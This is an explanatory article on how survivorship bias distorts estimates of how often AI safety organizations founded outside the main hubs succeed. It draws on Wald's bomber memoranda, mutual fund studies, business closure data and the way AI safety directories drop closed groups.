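# Survivorship bias in judging AI safety organizations outside the main hubs

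## What is being judged, and what survivorship bias is

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the people who do this work, and most of the donors who fund it, are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford, Cambridge, Washington DC, and Boston. Groups exist elsewhere too, and people keep starting more. A donor considering a new group in Sofia or Jakarta, or an official weighing a request for support, therefore wants to know how often AI safety groups founded outside the main hubs succeed.

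Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population by only the members that lasted. Looking at the AI safety organizations that exist outside the main hubs is therefore a poor way to estimate how often such organizations succeed, because it leaves out the ones that closed. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a full set of these organizations from their start, so the size of the error in this field has to be inferred.

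The groups do research, training, policy advice and community building (reading groups, introductory courses, meetups), often several at once. In Paris, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) advises officials in France, the EU and the UN, according to *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), its notice recruiting three more people. ACS, a Prague research group, studies systems made up of both humans and AIs, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile of its co-founder by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AI Safety Asia among its civil society reviewers.

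### Hubs, attempts and successes

From here on, "the main hubs" means the four areas named above. A non-hub group is an organization or organized project that works on AI safety and had its main base outside those areas when it started. The starting location matters because a group might begin in Warsaw, do well and move to London. Classifying it by its present address would count it as a success for London and not for Warsaw.

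An attempt is any group that started, whatever became of it. A success rate should be the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but it isn't always clear what counts as starting. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) is a set of notes by a contractor for MATS who spent several weeks that spring trying to find every organization working on AI safety. The contractor kept finding websites that somebody had put up in a weekend's enthusiasm, containing only a statement of how important the problem is, a call to action, and contact details. Counting a web page as a start would make nearly everything look like failure, while requiring paid staff would leave out most volunteer groups, including those that shut down because they never found the money to pay anyone.

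Closure is the end of a group's activity, whether or not the group failed. A group may close because it finished what it set out to do, or because its members all found jobs in the field, which may have been the point. A group that stays open has not necessarily succeeded. The same notes describe an advocacy group with nine staff and a six-figure advertising campaign whose value the author could not determine.

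A judgement needs a success criterion, which is an outcome, fixed in advance, that counts as success. It might be a policy text that cites the group's work, or a researcher placed in a safety job. CeSIA reports something close to the first. It says in a job advertisement that its contributions went into major documents such as the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their legal duties, but it does not name the passages. If the criterion is not fixed in advance, each surviving group can be judged by whatever it turned out to be good at, and none of them can fail. Concordia AI would succeed by publishing an annual report on AI safety in China, ACS by writing papers, and CeSIA by influencing a code.

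### What "the model works" can mean

Someone who says that the non-hub model works may mean that some groups succeed, so useful AI safety work is possible from Paris or Beijing. They may instead mean that most attempts succeed, or that money spent outside the hubs does as well as money spent in them. People switch between these very different claims without noticing.

One good surviving group is enough to show that some groups succeed, however many others failed and were forgotten. For example, a funder who believes that serious work only happens within reach of Berkeley is wrong if ACS does serious work.

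We can't tell from the survivors alone whether most attempts succeed, because the success rate also depends on how many attempts there were. If ten groups were thriving, for example, there could have been twelve attempts or two hundred.

The claim about money also requires knowing the number of attempts, the cost of the failed ones, and the same facts for the hubs. Failures in the hubs drop out of view too, so a donor who compares surviving organizations in both places may reach the right conclusion by luck. If the same share of failures is missing from both groups, and some failures remain visible, the donor will rank the two success rates correctly, even though both rates will look too high. But the shares may differ, and the group with the higher success rate may not offer better value for money. Most attempts outside the hubs might fail and still be worth funding as a group, because attempts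 there are cheap and one success in ten justifies the cost of the rest. Or most might succeed at something small, for a price that would have bought more in London.

### Wald's aircraft

The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, the American military examines bombers that return from missions, finds most of the holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and plans to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald, of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, says to armour the engines instead, because bombers hit there did not come back.

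In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman went back to the sources and found very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald left eight technical memoranda on aircraft damage. Five estimate a plane's chance of surviving once it has been hit, and only one covers the vulnerability of different parts. None contains recommendations for the military. As Casselman understands it, the research group's general policy was to answer the question it was given and leave military decisions to the military.

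The memoranda contain an example that is more useful here than the story. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime papers, Wald (1980) supposes that 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 are untouched, 32 have one hit, 20 have two, and 8 have three or more. The 60 damaged planes took 102 hits between them and all got home, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that hits do not bring planes down.

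But 20 planes are missing, and Wald's method accounts for them. It assumes that enemy fire downed all of them, and that a plane that has already been hit is no easier to shoot down than an undamaged one. Under these assumptions, 80 planes took at least one hit (the 60 that returned damaged and the 20 that did not return), and the counts are consistent only if each hit had about a 15 percent chance of downing the plane.

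Wald repeats the exercise for parts of the aircraft in a later memorandum, which seems to be the source of the popular story. In another invented example, the two engines make up 27 percent of the exposed area but took only 19 percent of the hits on returning planes. If shots land evenly over the surface, the missing engine hits must be on the planes that went down. Wald estimates a 39 percent chance that a single hit to an engine downs the plane, against 5 percent for a hit to the fuselage. He presents the example as hypothetical and goes no further than these estimates.

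The story has some basis. Casselman later added a postscript calling the original indignation overblown, after learning of a remark by W. Allen Wallis, a former member of the group. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, quotes the remark at greater length. Wallis recalled in 1980, nearly forty years later, that the military had been inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had assumed that hits on vulnerable parts would be missing from the sample. The confrontation, and the armour supposedly added to the engines as a result, have no such support. The picture that circulates with the story, an aircraft outline covered in red dots, isn't evidence either. Liu traced it to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who put fictitious dots on an outline around 2005.

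Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew how many had flown in combat, the first item in his list of data. Nobody has the corresponding number for AI safety groups outside the hubs. Wald could also reasonably guess what had happened to the missing planes. It is much harder to guess why a group has vanished, since it may have run out of money, merged with another group, or finished its work.

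The part-by-part memorandum applies to advice as well as to rates. A list of what successful groups have in common (they started small, say, and had a university nearby) is like a map of the holes on returning planes, because both leave out the failures. If the groups that failed also started small, then starting small does not explain why the others lasted. It might even have been a handicap that the survivors overcame. Finding out whether it helped or hurt requires data on the groups that failed.

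### Prominence, and how failures drop out

Prominence bias can add to survivorship bias. It arises when people study only the well-known groups among those that lasted. The two biases need different remedies, because a search for closed groups will still miss active but obscure ones, such as a volunteer course that has run for three years in Bulgarian or Thai and that no English-language post has ever mentioned.

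Even a careful count includes only the organizations and people its compiler knows about. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers hub and non-hub groups together, began with a spreadsheet of "known" technical AI safety organizations. It lists 70, of which 67 were still active. A 96 percent survival rate would be surprisingly high for groups founded over some fifteen years, and it is more likely that people compiling such a list think first of groups that still exist. (The author was measuring growth and claimed nothing about survival.) One commenter noticed that this edition had raised the 2022 edition's figures for past years, as though the compiler learned of researchers only long after they had begun, and suggested that the current figures might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author replied that the change came partly from adding more organizations and partly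 from using a different model.

A failed group can drop out of the record by closing, changing purpose or moving. If it closes, its website lapses, and the next person to draw up a list never hears of it. If it changes purpose or moves, it still appears somewhere, but under another heading. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* reports that Ought, a nonprofit for AI alignment research, transferred most of its staff in 2023 to Elicit, a company it had spun off. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the success criterion. Moves can also remove successes from the record, as with the imaginary Warsaw group, so the resulting error does not always make non-hub groups look better than they are.

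A project's end may also go unrecorded because nobody writes about it. In 2023, an organizer from Brazil recalled that many projects in low- and middle-income countries had frozen, slowed or effectively died after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and their funding was cut off, but named none of those that died. Records are easily lost, even those of a group as prominent as the Statistical Research Group, which had two future Nobel laureates in economics on its staff. When it closed in 1946, Wallis took home a box of loose papers, and around 1980 he gave it to Phil DePoy, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, to see whether anything in it was worth saving. DePoy kept Wald's memoranda and, as Casselman reports, decided that most of the rest was not worth preserving. Three volunteers who ran a reading group for a year will usually leave no papers for anyone to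 sort through.

Active groups, meanwhile, produce evidence of themselves through their ordinary work. CeSIA's list of achievements appears in a job advertisement. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026), a call for applicants, announced that Prague would host a sixth summer school on AI alignment in July 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was still putting out new issues at the end of October 2026. A closed group has no jobs or places to advertise. It is also hard to tell whether a silent group has closed. The contractor who complained of abandoned websites gave one as an example, then heard that its owners might still be working quietly.

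In mid-2025, an organizer planning to work from Zürich wrote a proposal for building up the field in continental Europe. It illustrates the kind of evidence people reason from, though it is only one example; a commenter who looked for others with a specifically European perspective had found none. The proposal would grow local groups into national organizations and then link those into an international network. It offers case studies for the national stage. The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million from the government. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with a few volunteers who organized courses. Effective Altruism Switzerland grew out of a group in Geneva, and CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, which French students had started.

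All of these organizations were still operating at the time of writing. The British institute is in a main hub and the Swiss organization promotes effective altruism in general, so only the Bulgarian and French cases bear directly on AI safety groups outside the hubs. The two models from outside the field, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Good Food Institute, have also survived.

The author wanted to show possible routes, called the list incomplete and claimed no success rate. The author also accepts that a local group may attract nobody, in which case the city, the idea or the execution is wrong, and the founders have found this out without losing much. But the proposal gives no example of such a group. Even its one disappointing case, the European Network for AI Safety, is still active, and the author thinks it has stayed small mainly because it lacks money and strong national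 organizations to build on. That may well be right, but testing it would require finding networks that had the money and closed anyway, or searching for them and finding none.

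## How leaving out failures changes a success rate

The error from leaving out closed groups depends on what share of all groups closed and how much worse they did than the survivors. In an invented example, people start 50 AI safety groups outside the main hubs, and a group succeeds if it places at least one researcher in a safety job. Twenty groups are still running, and 12 of those have succeeded. The other 30 closed, and only 3 of them had placed anyone. The success rate is 60 percent among the survivors (12 of 20) but 30 percent among all the groups (15 of 50).

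Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A donor deciding whether to renew a grant to a group that has already lasted might reasonably start from 60 percent, while a donor paying someone to start a new group should start from 30 percent.

The calculation works for any numbers. Let c be the share of attempts that closed, S the success rate among survivors, and D the success rate among the closed (defunct) groups. The true rate, T, is the average of S and D, weighted by the number of groups of each kind:

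T = (1 − c)S + cD

Subtracting T from S gives the error:

S − T = c(S − D)

The survivors' average minus the average for all groups equals the share of groups that closed times the gap between the survivors' average and the closed groups' average. In the example, 60 percent of the groups closed, and the success rate was 60 percent among survivors and 10 percent among closed groups, so the error is 0.6 × 50, or 30 percentage points. Because this is arithmetic, it holds whatever made the groups close, and for any outcome that can be averaged, such as papers per group.

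Leaving out the closed groups causes no error if they succeeded at the same rate as the survivors, however many closed. If 18 of the 30 closed groups had placed a researcher, 30 of the 50 attempts would have succeeded, which is 60 percent, the same rate as among the survivors. If 24 of the 30 had placed one, the true rate would be 72 percent, and counting only the survivors would make non-hub groups look worse than they are.

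That last case is plausible because some organizations close once they have completed their mission. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) draws on accounts from former executives and board members of 31 nonprofits that closed in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area between 1980 and 1994. In its model, when a nonprofit completes its mission, people lose interest and begin to leave, perhaps bicker over whether to find a new mission, and then close the organization without trying to save it. When a programme fails, outside support is lost or money runs short, they instead try frantically to expand or cut back, and close if that doesn't work.

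Closed groups probably did worse on most criteria, if only because they had less time. A group that closed after eight months, for example, had only those months to place someone. If a donor counts survival itself as success, survivors score 100 percent and closed groups score zero, which is the widest possible gap. Leaving out the closed groups then overstates the success rate by the share of groups that closed.

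Prominence bias adds to the error in the same way. Suppose the donor has heard of only ten of the 20 surviving groups, and nine of those ten succeeded. The success rate then appears to be 90 percent. The donor has left out 40 of the 50 attempts, and 6 of those 40 succeeded (15 percent). The gap between the two rates is 75 points, and multiplying it by the share of attempts left out, 0.8, gives an error of 60 points. Half of that error comes from ignoring the closed groups and half from ignoring the obscure survivors, so a donor who tracked down only the other ten survivors would still overestimate the success rate by 30 points.

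### How large the error was in mutual funds

Financial researchers have measured survivorship bias in mutual funds. Investment companies close weak funds or merge them into others, so a list of today's funds leaves out many poor performers.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Their main sample had 188 American stock funds with at least $15 million each, and 42 of those had merged into other funds by the end of 1993. After an adjustment for risk, the surviving funds fell short of their benchmark by an average of 0.13 percent a year, compared with 2.88 percent for the funds that disappeared.

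*A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001), a later paper by the same researchers, added the small funds that they had first left out. Small funds had disappeared far more often than the larger ones, 83 out of 154, which brought the total to 125 of 342 funds, or about 37 percent. The funds that disappeared had performed 2.75 points a year worse than the survivors. Since 37 percent of 2.75 is about 1, leaving them out raised the average by about 1 point a year (0.9 points in the 1996 study, which used a similar method). The survivors fell short by only 0.13 percent, while all 342 funds together fell short by 1.13 percent, so counting only the survivors hid nearly all of the funds' poor performance.

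This calculation was partly guesswork. Many of the small funds had left no record of monthly returns, so Elton and colleagues assumed that surviving small funds performed like surviving large ones, and closed small funds like closed large ones. They knew c for the small funds but took S and D from the large ones. Anyone estimating a success rate for AI safety groups outside the hubs would have to borrow all three values from elsewhere or find them.

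The 2001 paper was mainly about a database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. The database listed the closed funds but had no monthly returns for 51 of the small funds, 50 of which had merged or closed. A researcher who used only the 281 funds with complete monthly returns, 66 of which had disappeared, would have put the average shortfall at 0.77 percent. That is much closer to 1.13 percent than the survivors' figure is, but still 0.36 points too favourable.

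A search for closed AI safety groups could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher finds ten of the 30 closed groups among the 50 invented ones, and one of the ten had succeeded. The estimate falls from 60 percent to a more accurate 13 in 30, or 43 percent. But successful groups are probably easier to find after they close, since the people they placed will mention them. If the ten include all three of the closed groups that succeeded, the estimate falls only to 50 percent, and the researcher may think the bias has been corrected.

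The error also grows with the length of the period studied. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002), a larger study, covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared. The missing funds had done about 4 percent a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples, and about 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years.

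Their explanation is that companies close funds after several bad years, not after one. Suppose a fund closes whenever its returns over two years total too little. Most years in a survivor's record have then passed two tests, one with the year before and one with the year after. The latest year has passed only one, because the next test hasn't happened yet. That year is the whole of a one-year sample but only a twentieth of a twenty-year sample. AI safety groups don't face a rule like this, but a donor who looks back over ten years should still usually expect a larger error than one who looks back over two, because more of the attempts will have closed.

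Funds that left the data performed very differently depending on why they left. Compared with other funds that had the same objective, survivors did 0.10 percent a month better, liquidated funds did 0.45 percent worse, and merged funds did 0.19 percent worse. But the 36 funds that had left for unknown reasons, or because the database's manager had dropped them, did 0.03 percent better than their peers. Leaving out only those 36 would have caused almost no error. So a group's disappearance from a list isn't enough to show that it failed, since the compiler may have stopped listing it while it was still active.

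More recent figures are similar in size. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, an analysis by the fund company Dimensional, reports that the median surviving fund trailed its benchmark by 0.07 percent a month, and the median of all funds by 0.12 percent. The difference is 0.6 percentage points a year.

These figures measure investment returns, not the share of groups that met a criterion, so they don't apply directly to AI safety groups. But they suggest the error could be larger for AI safety groups, because new organizations usually close much faster than funds do. Carhart and colleagues found that 3.6 percent of funds disappeared in an average year, which would remove about 17 percent over five years.

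### How many groups might be missing

Nobody has measured what share of non-hub AI safety groups close. The nearest figures are for new businesses and, less reliably, for nonprofits.

Axios (2025) reported, from Bureau of Labor Statistics data, that 51.6 percent of the American businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, in March 2024. The survival rate ranged from 41.1 percent in Washington state to 57.6 percent in West Virginia. About a third of new businesses last ten years, according to the Bureau's *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024).

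Academic studies disagree more widely. In *Out of sight but not out of mind*, Yang and Aldrich (2012) reviewed earlier work and found five-year survival rates from 20 to about 70 percent. A comparison of 21 rich countries gave an average of 52 percent, and a study of German founders gave 63 percent. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between industries, countries and periods, but Yang and Aldrich think much of it comes from how researchers found the firms.

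Most researchers use official registers, but many ventures end before they register. Yang and Aldrich cite one count in which only 26 percent of new ventures in the United States had formally registered with a government agency. Founders in Sweden tend to register before doing anything else, so registers there should miss fewer ventures. The official American data on business survival also exclude businesses with no employees. Data like these would leave out most volunteer-run AI safety groups, including the ones that lasted.

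To avoid relying on the registers, a group of American researchers screened 31,845 adults to find people who were starting a business. They found 1,214 and interviewed them again each year for five years. Yang and Aldrich used the results to check the registers and found that registered ventures survived longer than unregistered ones. Even this survey missed some failures. Someone who started a business in January and gave up in March would not appear in a survey that began in June. Statisticians call this left truncation, and researchers who don't correct for it will overestimate survival.

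Closure rates for nonprofits are harder to find. The Minneapolis study gives none, because Duckles and colleagues interviewed people only from organizations that had closed. Yang and Aldrich cite a 1986 study of voluntary social service organizations in which the yearly risk of closing was 5.2 percent at first, 3.7 percent in the fifth year, and 2.7 percent in the tenth. At those rates, roughly a fifth would have closed after five years and three in ten after ten years, far fewer than among businesses.

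Official registers of nonprofits can make survival rates look higher than they are. Nonprofit Quarterly explains that the IRS did not require small nonprofits to report and assumed they were still operating. When it began requiring reports, it found that many had closed some time before.

Estimates in these sources of the share that closes within five years range from a fifth to four fifths. The table shows the true success rate for all attempts across that range, assuming that 60 percent of the surviving AI safety groups succeeded, as in the invented example.

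| Share of attempts that closed | If 10% of closed groups succeeded | If 30% of closed groups succeeded | If 60% of closed groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Even if we knew that half of the attempts had closed, the true success rate could still be 35 percent or 60 percent, depending on what the closed groups had achieved. Their achievements may be hard to determine, even for someone who knows a group's history well. Duckles and colleagues point out that nonprofits often count volunteers, donations or people served because they can't measure the results they exist to produce.

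AI safety groups may well not close at the same rate as businesses, either. A business that can't pay its bills has to close. A volunteer reading group has hardly any bills, so it can last for years while achieving very little, but it can also end within a week when its two organizers graduate. Groups with paid staff often depend on the same few donors, so many can lose their funding at once, as happened when FTX collapsed. The closure rate in one period may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the next.

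Closing probably also means something different for an AI safety group than for a business. Of the 648 people in the American survey who gave up on their business, only seven said they had sold it, and in 87 percent of cases nobody else carried it on. Most of those endings were presumably disappointments. An AI safety group that closes may have passed its course on to a university or sent its members into the field, which would count as success by some criteria.

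### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Missing failures can also mislead donors and founders about which practices work. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) showed that a risky practice with no average benefit can look beneficial to someone who sees only the organizations that lasted.

In another example with invented numbers, a hundred new AI safety groups each receive the same grant. Fifty of them spread the money over several small courses, and each places two researchers in safety jobs. The other fifty each spend the whole grant on one large fellowship. Twenty-five of these fellowships go well and place four researchers each. The other twenty-five attract no suitable applicants and place nobody, and the groups that ran them close because they have no money left.

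The fellowship groups placed an average of two researchers each, the same as the course groups. But a visitor who arrives a few years later finds 50 course groups with two placements each and 25 fellowship groups with four each, so fellowships seem to work twice as well. If the visitor looks only at the 25 most successful groups, they will see only fellowship groups.

The practice can look good even if it is harmful. Suppose only 20 of the 50 fellowships had worked. The average would be 1.6 placements, worse than for the courses, but the surviving fellowship groups would still have four each. The visitor might notice that there were fewer of these groups, but couldn't tell whether the practice was harmful or just uncommon without knowing how many groups had tried it.

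Denrell's argument applies to any practice that makes results more variable, provided that the groups with the worst results disappear. His examples include concentrating resources on one thing instead of spreading them, and relying on unreliable or poorly informed practices. Among survivors, these practices look better than more careful ones.

Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how the idea came to Denrell. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought the same qualities were necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since someone who gives up early or can't persuade anyone to help doesn't lose much of other people's money. He also complained that people call the same behaviour visionary when it worked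 and reckless when it didn't.

A decade earlier, Brown and colleagues (1992) had found something similar in finance. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* gave numerical examples in which leaving out failed funds was enough to explain why good funds appeared to stay good. Suppose some funds are steady and others volatile, with the same average return, and any fund with a bad enough year closes. The volatile funds that remain must have avoided a bad year, so their average return is high. If they must also survive the following year to be in the data, their average is high again, and they appear to have a lasting skill.

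In the actual fund data, the effect went the other way. Carhart and colleagues found that good performance seemed less persistent when they left out closed funds. Companies tended to close funds after several bad years, so leaving these out removed the funds that kept losing, which had provided much of the evidence that performance persisted. Missing failures can therefore distort a lesson in either direction, and guessing which requires some knowledge of why organizations close.

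For AI safety groups, Denrell's version seems most likely to apply to decisions that could use up all of a group's money or goodwill, such as hiring staff before a second grant has arrived. It applies less well to a volunteer group whose failed project took a few weekends. The group can try something else next term, and the failure may stay visible because the group still exists.

The proposal for continental Europe described earlier would have local groups grow into national organizations, and its examples were organizations that had done so. Growing may well be a good idea, but it can also cause a group to fail, because a group that used to run on spare time then has to pay salaries and fund a larger budget. The examples would leave out groups that tried to grow and ran out of money, as well as some that stayed small and did useful work without attracting attention. A founder deciding whether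 to expand needs to compare all the groups that tried it with similar groups that did not.

Studying only the most famous groups makes this worse. Denrell says some of his later papers show that high and sustained performance can be a sign of risky and inefficient practices. If extreme results come mostly from taking large risks, many of the top groups will have taken large risks and been lucky, so a founder might learn more from groups that did fairly well.

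Some differences between groups may have no useful explanation. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that if companies' growth is nearly random, studying fast-growing companies can't teach us much about what causes growth. Coad, Storey and colleagues, in *Growth paths and survival chances*, similarly treat new firms' performance as a random walk and compare the firms to gamblers who may go broke. A gambler with little money tends to go broke sooner than a rich one, even if they play equally well. If AI safety groups are like this, adding the failures would correct the success rate but would not reveal much about what the failed groups did wrong, since perhaps they only had three months of savings when the survivors had twelve.

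### When a few large successes carry nearly all the value

One could accept all of this and still think that the forgotten failures hardly matter, because most of the good that AI safety groups do may come from very few of them. One group might train the person who makes an important discovery, or get a crucial clause into a law, while the rest do little or no good. A count that weights every success equally would then measure the wrong thing.

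Suppose that, in the 50-group example, one of the 12 successful survivors did 1,000 units of good, and each of the other 14 successful groups, including the three that closed, did 10. The total is 1,140. Leaving out every closed group gives 1,110, which is less than 3 percent too low. That is accurate enough for judging whether AI safety work outside the hubs has been worth anything.

The objection is correct about the total as long as the forgotten groups did little good or harm and the one large success is in the data. A failed group could do harm, for example by giving officials bad advice or making them unwilling to listen to the next group. If the large success had moved to London and everyone now thought of it as a London group, the total for non-hub groups would be almost entirely wrong.

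But donors also have to consider cost. If each group cost $100,000, the survivors cost $2 million and did 1,110 units of good, or about $1,800 per unit. All 50 groups cost $5 million and did 1,140 units, or about $4,400 per unit. A donor who left out the closed groups would expect a grant programme to be more than twice as cost-effective as it was. The mistake is smaller if failures are cheap. If each closed group had spent only $20,000 before it stopped, the true cost would be about $2,300 per unit. This is an argument for small first grants, but a donor can't make it confidently without knowing how many groups failed and what they spent.

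Leaving out failures also lowers the apparent cost per ordinary success. At $100,000 a group, counting only the survivors gives about $167,000 per success, but the true figure was $333,000.

The number of attempts also matters for predictions. One large success among 20 surviving groups suggests a 5 percent chance of large success per group, but if those 20 survived from 50 attempts, the estimate falls to 2 percent. If a donor funds another 50 groups and their outcomes are independent, the chance that none becomes a large success is about 8 percent at the higher rate and about 36 percent at the lower one. A single large success is very little evidence for estimating either rate, and it may have been luck.

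A founder usually has more at stake than a donor, because a donor can spread money over many groups while a founder has only one. Someone thinking of leaving a job in Warsaw to start a group would take little comfort in another group having done enough good to justify all 50. That person's chance of even an ordinary success is 30 percent, not 60.

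## How directories of AI safety groups lose the ones that ended

Working out that chance for real groups requires a list of them, and public directories are the easiest source. But AI safety directories exist to help people find courses, jobs and collaborators, so their maintainers deliberately leave out closed groups.

### The rule that an entry must still be active

In April 2023, Hamish's *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* announced an illustrated map of AI safety organizations, people and resources. The map's entries came from a public spreadsheet, and anyone could suggest changes by commenting on the spreadsheet, filling in a form or posting in a chat channel.

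*AI Safety World*, an undated page, lists the directory's criteria. An entry must aim to reduce existential risk from AI, roughly the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. It must have produced at least one output towards that aim, such as a research paper or a media publication. It must also "still be active and expected to produce more outputs".

Suppose a group starts in Jakarta in January and plans to publish a policy paper in the autumn. If its members give up in August, it never qualifies for the directory. If they publish in October and disband in December, it qualifies for two months, and someone has to suggest it in that time. If it lasts three years and then closes or turns to another subject, it no longer qualifies and has to be removed. In each case, someone who opens the directory afterwards will find no record of the group.

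The compilers list a group only if they also expect more outputs from it, so they can leave out one that still exists but seems to be fading. This would skew the results even for a researcher who saved the 2023 list and checked it again years later. The listed groups had already survived long enough to produce something, and the compilers expected them to continue, so they would probably last longer than a typical new group.

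The page allows exceptions for new entries whose founders have a good track record, especially training programmes, which often take a long time to produce a first output and benefit from early visibility. Founders who have worked in Berkeley or London can probably show a track record more easily than first-time organizers in Jakarta. If so, the directory is more likely to have recorded a new group before it failed if the group was in a hub.

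The rule makes sense for a directory, since a student looking for a course has no use for one that ended in 2022. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) similarly lists only programmes that are running and can name a recent or upcoming cohort. *AISafety.com*, a post introducing a larger collection of directories, explains that volunteers built the collection on a very small budget because people had trouble finding the right resources. The volunteers had little reason to spend time on groups that nobody could join.

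If a donor used a list of active groups to work out how often new groups succeed, the calculation would include only groups that had lasted. *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs* turned one version of the map's data into flashcards covering 167 organizations, projects and programmes "currently active in the field". *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models* suggests using the map to find which dangers have too few groups working on them, which could guide funding. A list of active groups suits that purpose, because a closed group isn't filling any gap.

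### What a graveyard can and can't hold

The map later moved to AISafety.com. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a new version with 16 categories and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which the team thought people would find useful to see. This is better than deleting them, since a researcher can at least take the names in the graveyard and try to find out what happened to each group.

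The announcement gives no procedure for moving an entry to the graveyard. The team asks readers what to add, remove or modify, so presumably it moves an entry after someone notices that the project has ended. A group that was never on the map can't get into the graveyard this way. The team could add such a group after it closed, but only if somebody remembered it and thought it worth mentioning.

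People are more likely to write in about a group that still exists, because hardly anyone has a reason to report one that ended, such as three volunteers who stopped meeting in 2021. Four days after the announcement, a reader asked whether Robertson had deliberately left Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, off the map. Robertson had listed it only in a separate directory of funders, and added it to the map the same day.

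A graveyard can therefore make a directory look more complete than it is. In the earlier invented example, 50 groups started and 20 were still running. Suppose a directory lists all 20, and its graveyard lists five of the 30 that closed. A donor who counts all 25 would conclude that 80 percent survived, when the true figure is 40 percent. A donor who saw only the 20 active groups would at least know that the list couldn't provide a survival rate.

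The two parts are also hard to keep separate. In March 2026 the map's active entries still included the Alignment Research Group at New York University, although *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates its closure to 2024. They also included AI Safety Support, with a note that it now mainly hosted a list of links. These entries could mislead a job seeker, but they help someone estimating a success rate, because they preserve a record of groups that a stricter compiler would have removed.

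Automating the directories might make this problem worse. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS in the spring of 2026 calls the result a snapshot and says it came almost entirely from public information. A commenter on the contractor's post, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, hopes that future maps will update themselves, perhaps using language models and programs that read websites. Such a map could drop a group within days of its website lapsing. Unless somebody saved earlier versions of the map, the group would then be harder to find than it is now.

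Another team used a more careful procedure for its graveyard. *Methodology* explains how the team reviewed technical AI safety research for the year to the end of November 2025. The team sorted the work into about 70 research agendas, or lines of work that may involve several organizations. It put agendas with no public output that year at the bottom of the review and inactive ones in the graveyard. In most of these cases, it asked people involved whether it had missed anything. The review also has a separate section for organizations that were active but had published no technical safety work that year, so readers can distinguish them from organizations that have ended.

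Asking the people involved is much more reliable than judging from a website. But the reviewers built their list of agendas partly from the previous year's, and they admit that they mostly capture work that someone could write a paper about. A group in Manila that ran an introductory course for two years would probably never have been in the review. An organization can also drop an agenda and carry on with something else, so counting dropped agendas doesn't give the number of closed groups.

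### A table with three closures

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, is the most useful of these lists for studying closures because its table of technical organizations has a column for the year each one closed. Only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Sam Bowman's group at NYU have a date in that column. The 96 percent survival rate mentioned earlier is based on those three entries.

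MIRI's closure date marks the end of its technical research, not of the organization, which appears again in the table of non-technical organizations as an advocacy group founded in 2024. The Oxford institute was in a main hub. New York is outside the hubs as defined here, so the NYU group counts as a closed non-hub group, but a research group at a large American university is very weak evidence about the prospects of a new organization in Sofia.

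The table suggests that other closures are missing. All three closure dates are in 2024, the year before McAleese published the analysis, although the founding dates go back to 2000. It is more likely that people have forgotten earlier closures than that no technical AI safety organization closed in the first 23 years. Ought, a fairly well-known alignment nonprofit that moved most of its staff to a company in 2023, isn't listed as either active or closed.

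The organizations' sizes also suggest that some closures are missing. McAleese estimates how many full-time-equivalent staff each organization has working on safety. Twenty-one of the entries have three or fewer, and none of those has a closure date. The three entries with closure dates had between five and ten. Small mutual funds disappeared much more often than large ones, and it would be surprising if small AI safety groups were less likely to close than large ones. Some small groups probably closed and left too little behind for McAleese to find.

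The way McAleese compiled the list makes this likely. McAleese told commenters that the names came from Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. McAleese then visited each organization's website and estimated its staff size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. MATS also shared some data. An organization that still has a website and a team page is much easier to find this way than one whose site has lapsed.

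The non-technical table, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has no column for closures, so all 45 organizations in it, including CeSIA and Concordia AI, appear to be active. Readers therefore can't use it to find out how many policy groups outside the hubs have closed, and these may be a large share of all non-hub groups. Neither table records changes of purpose, which matters for entries such as GoodAI, a Czech company that the technical table lists as active.

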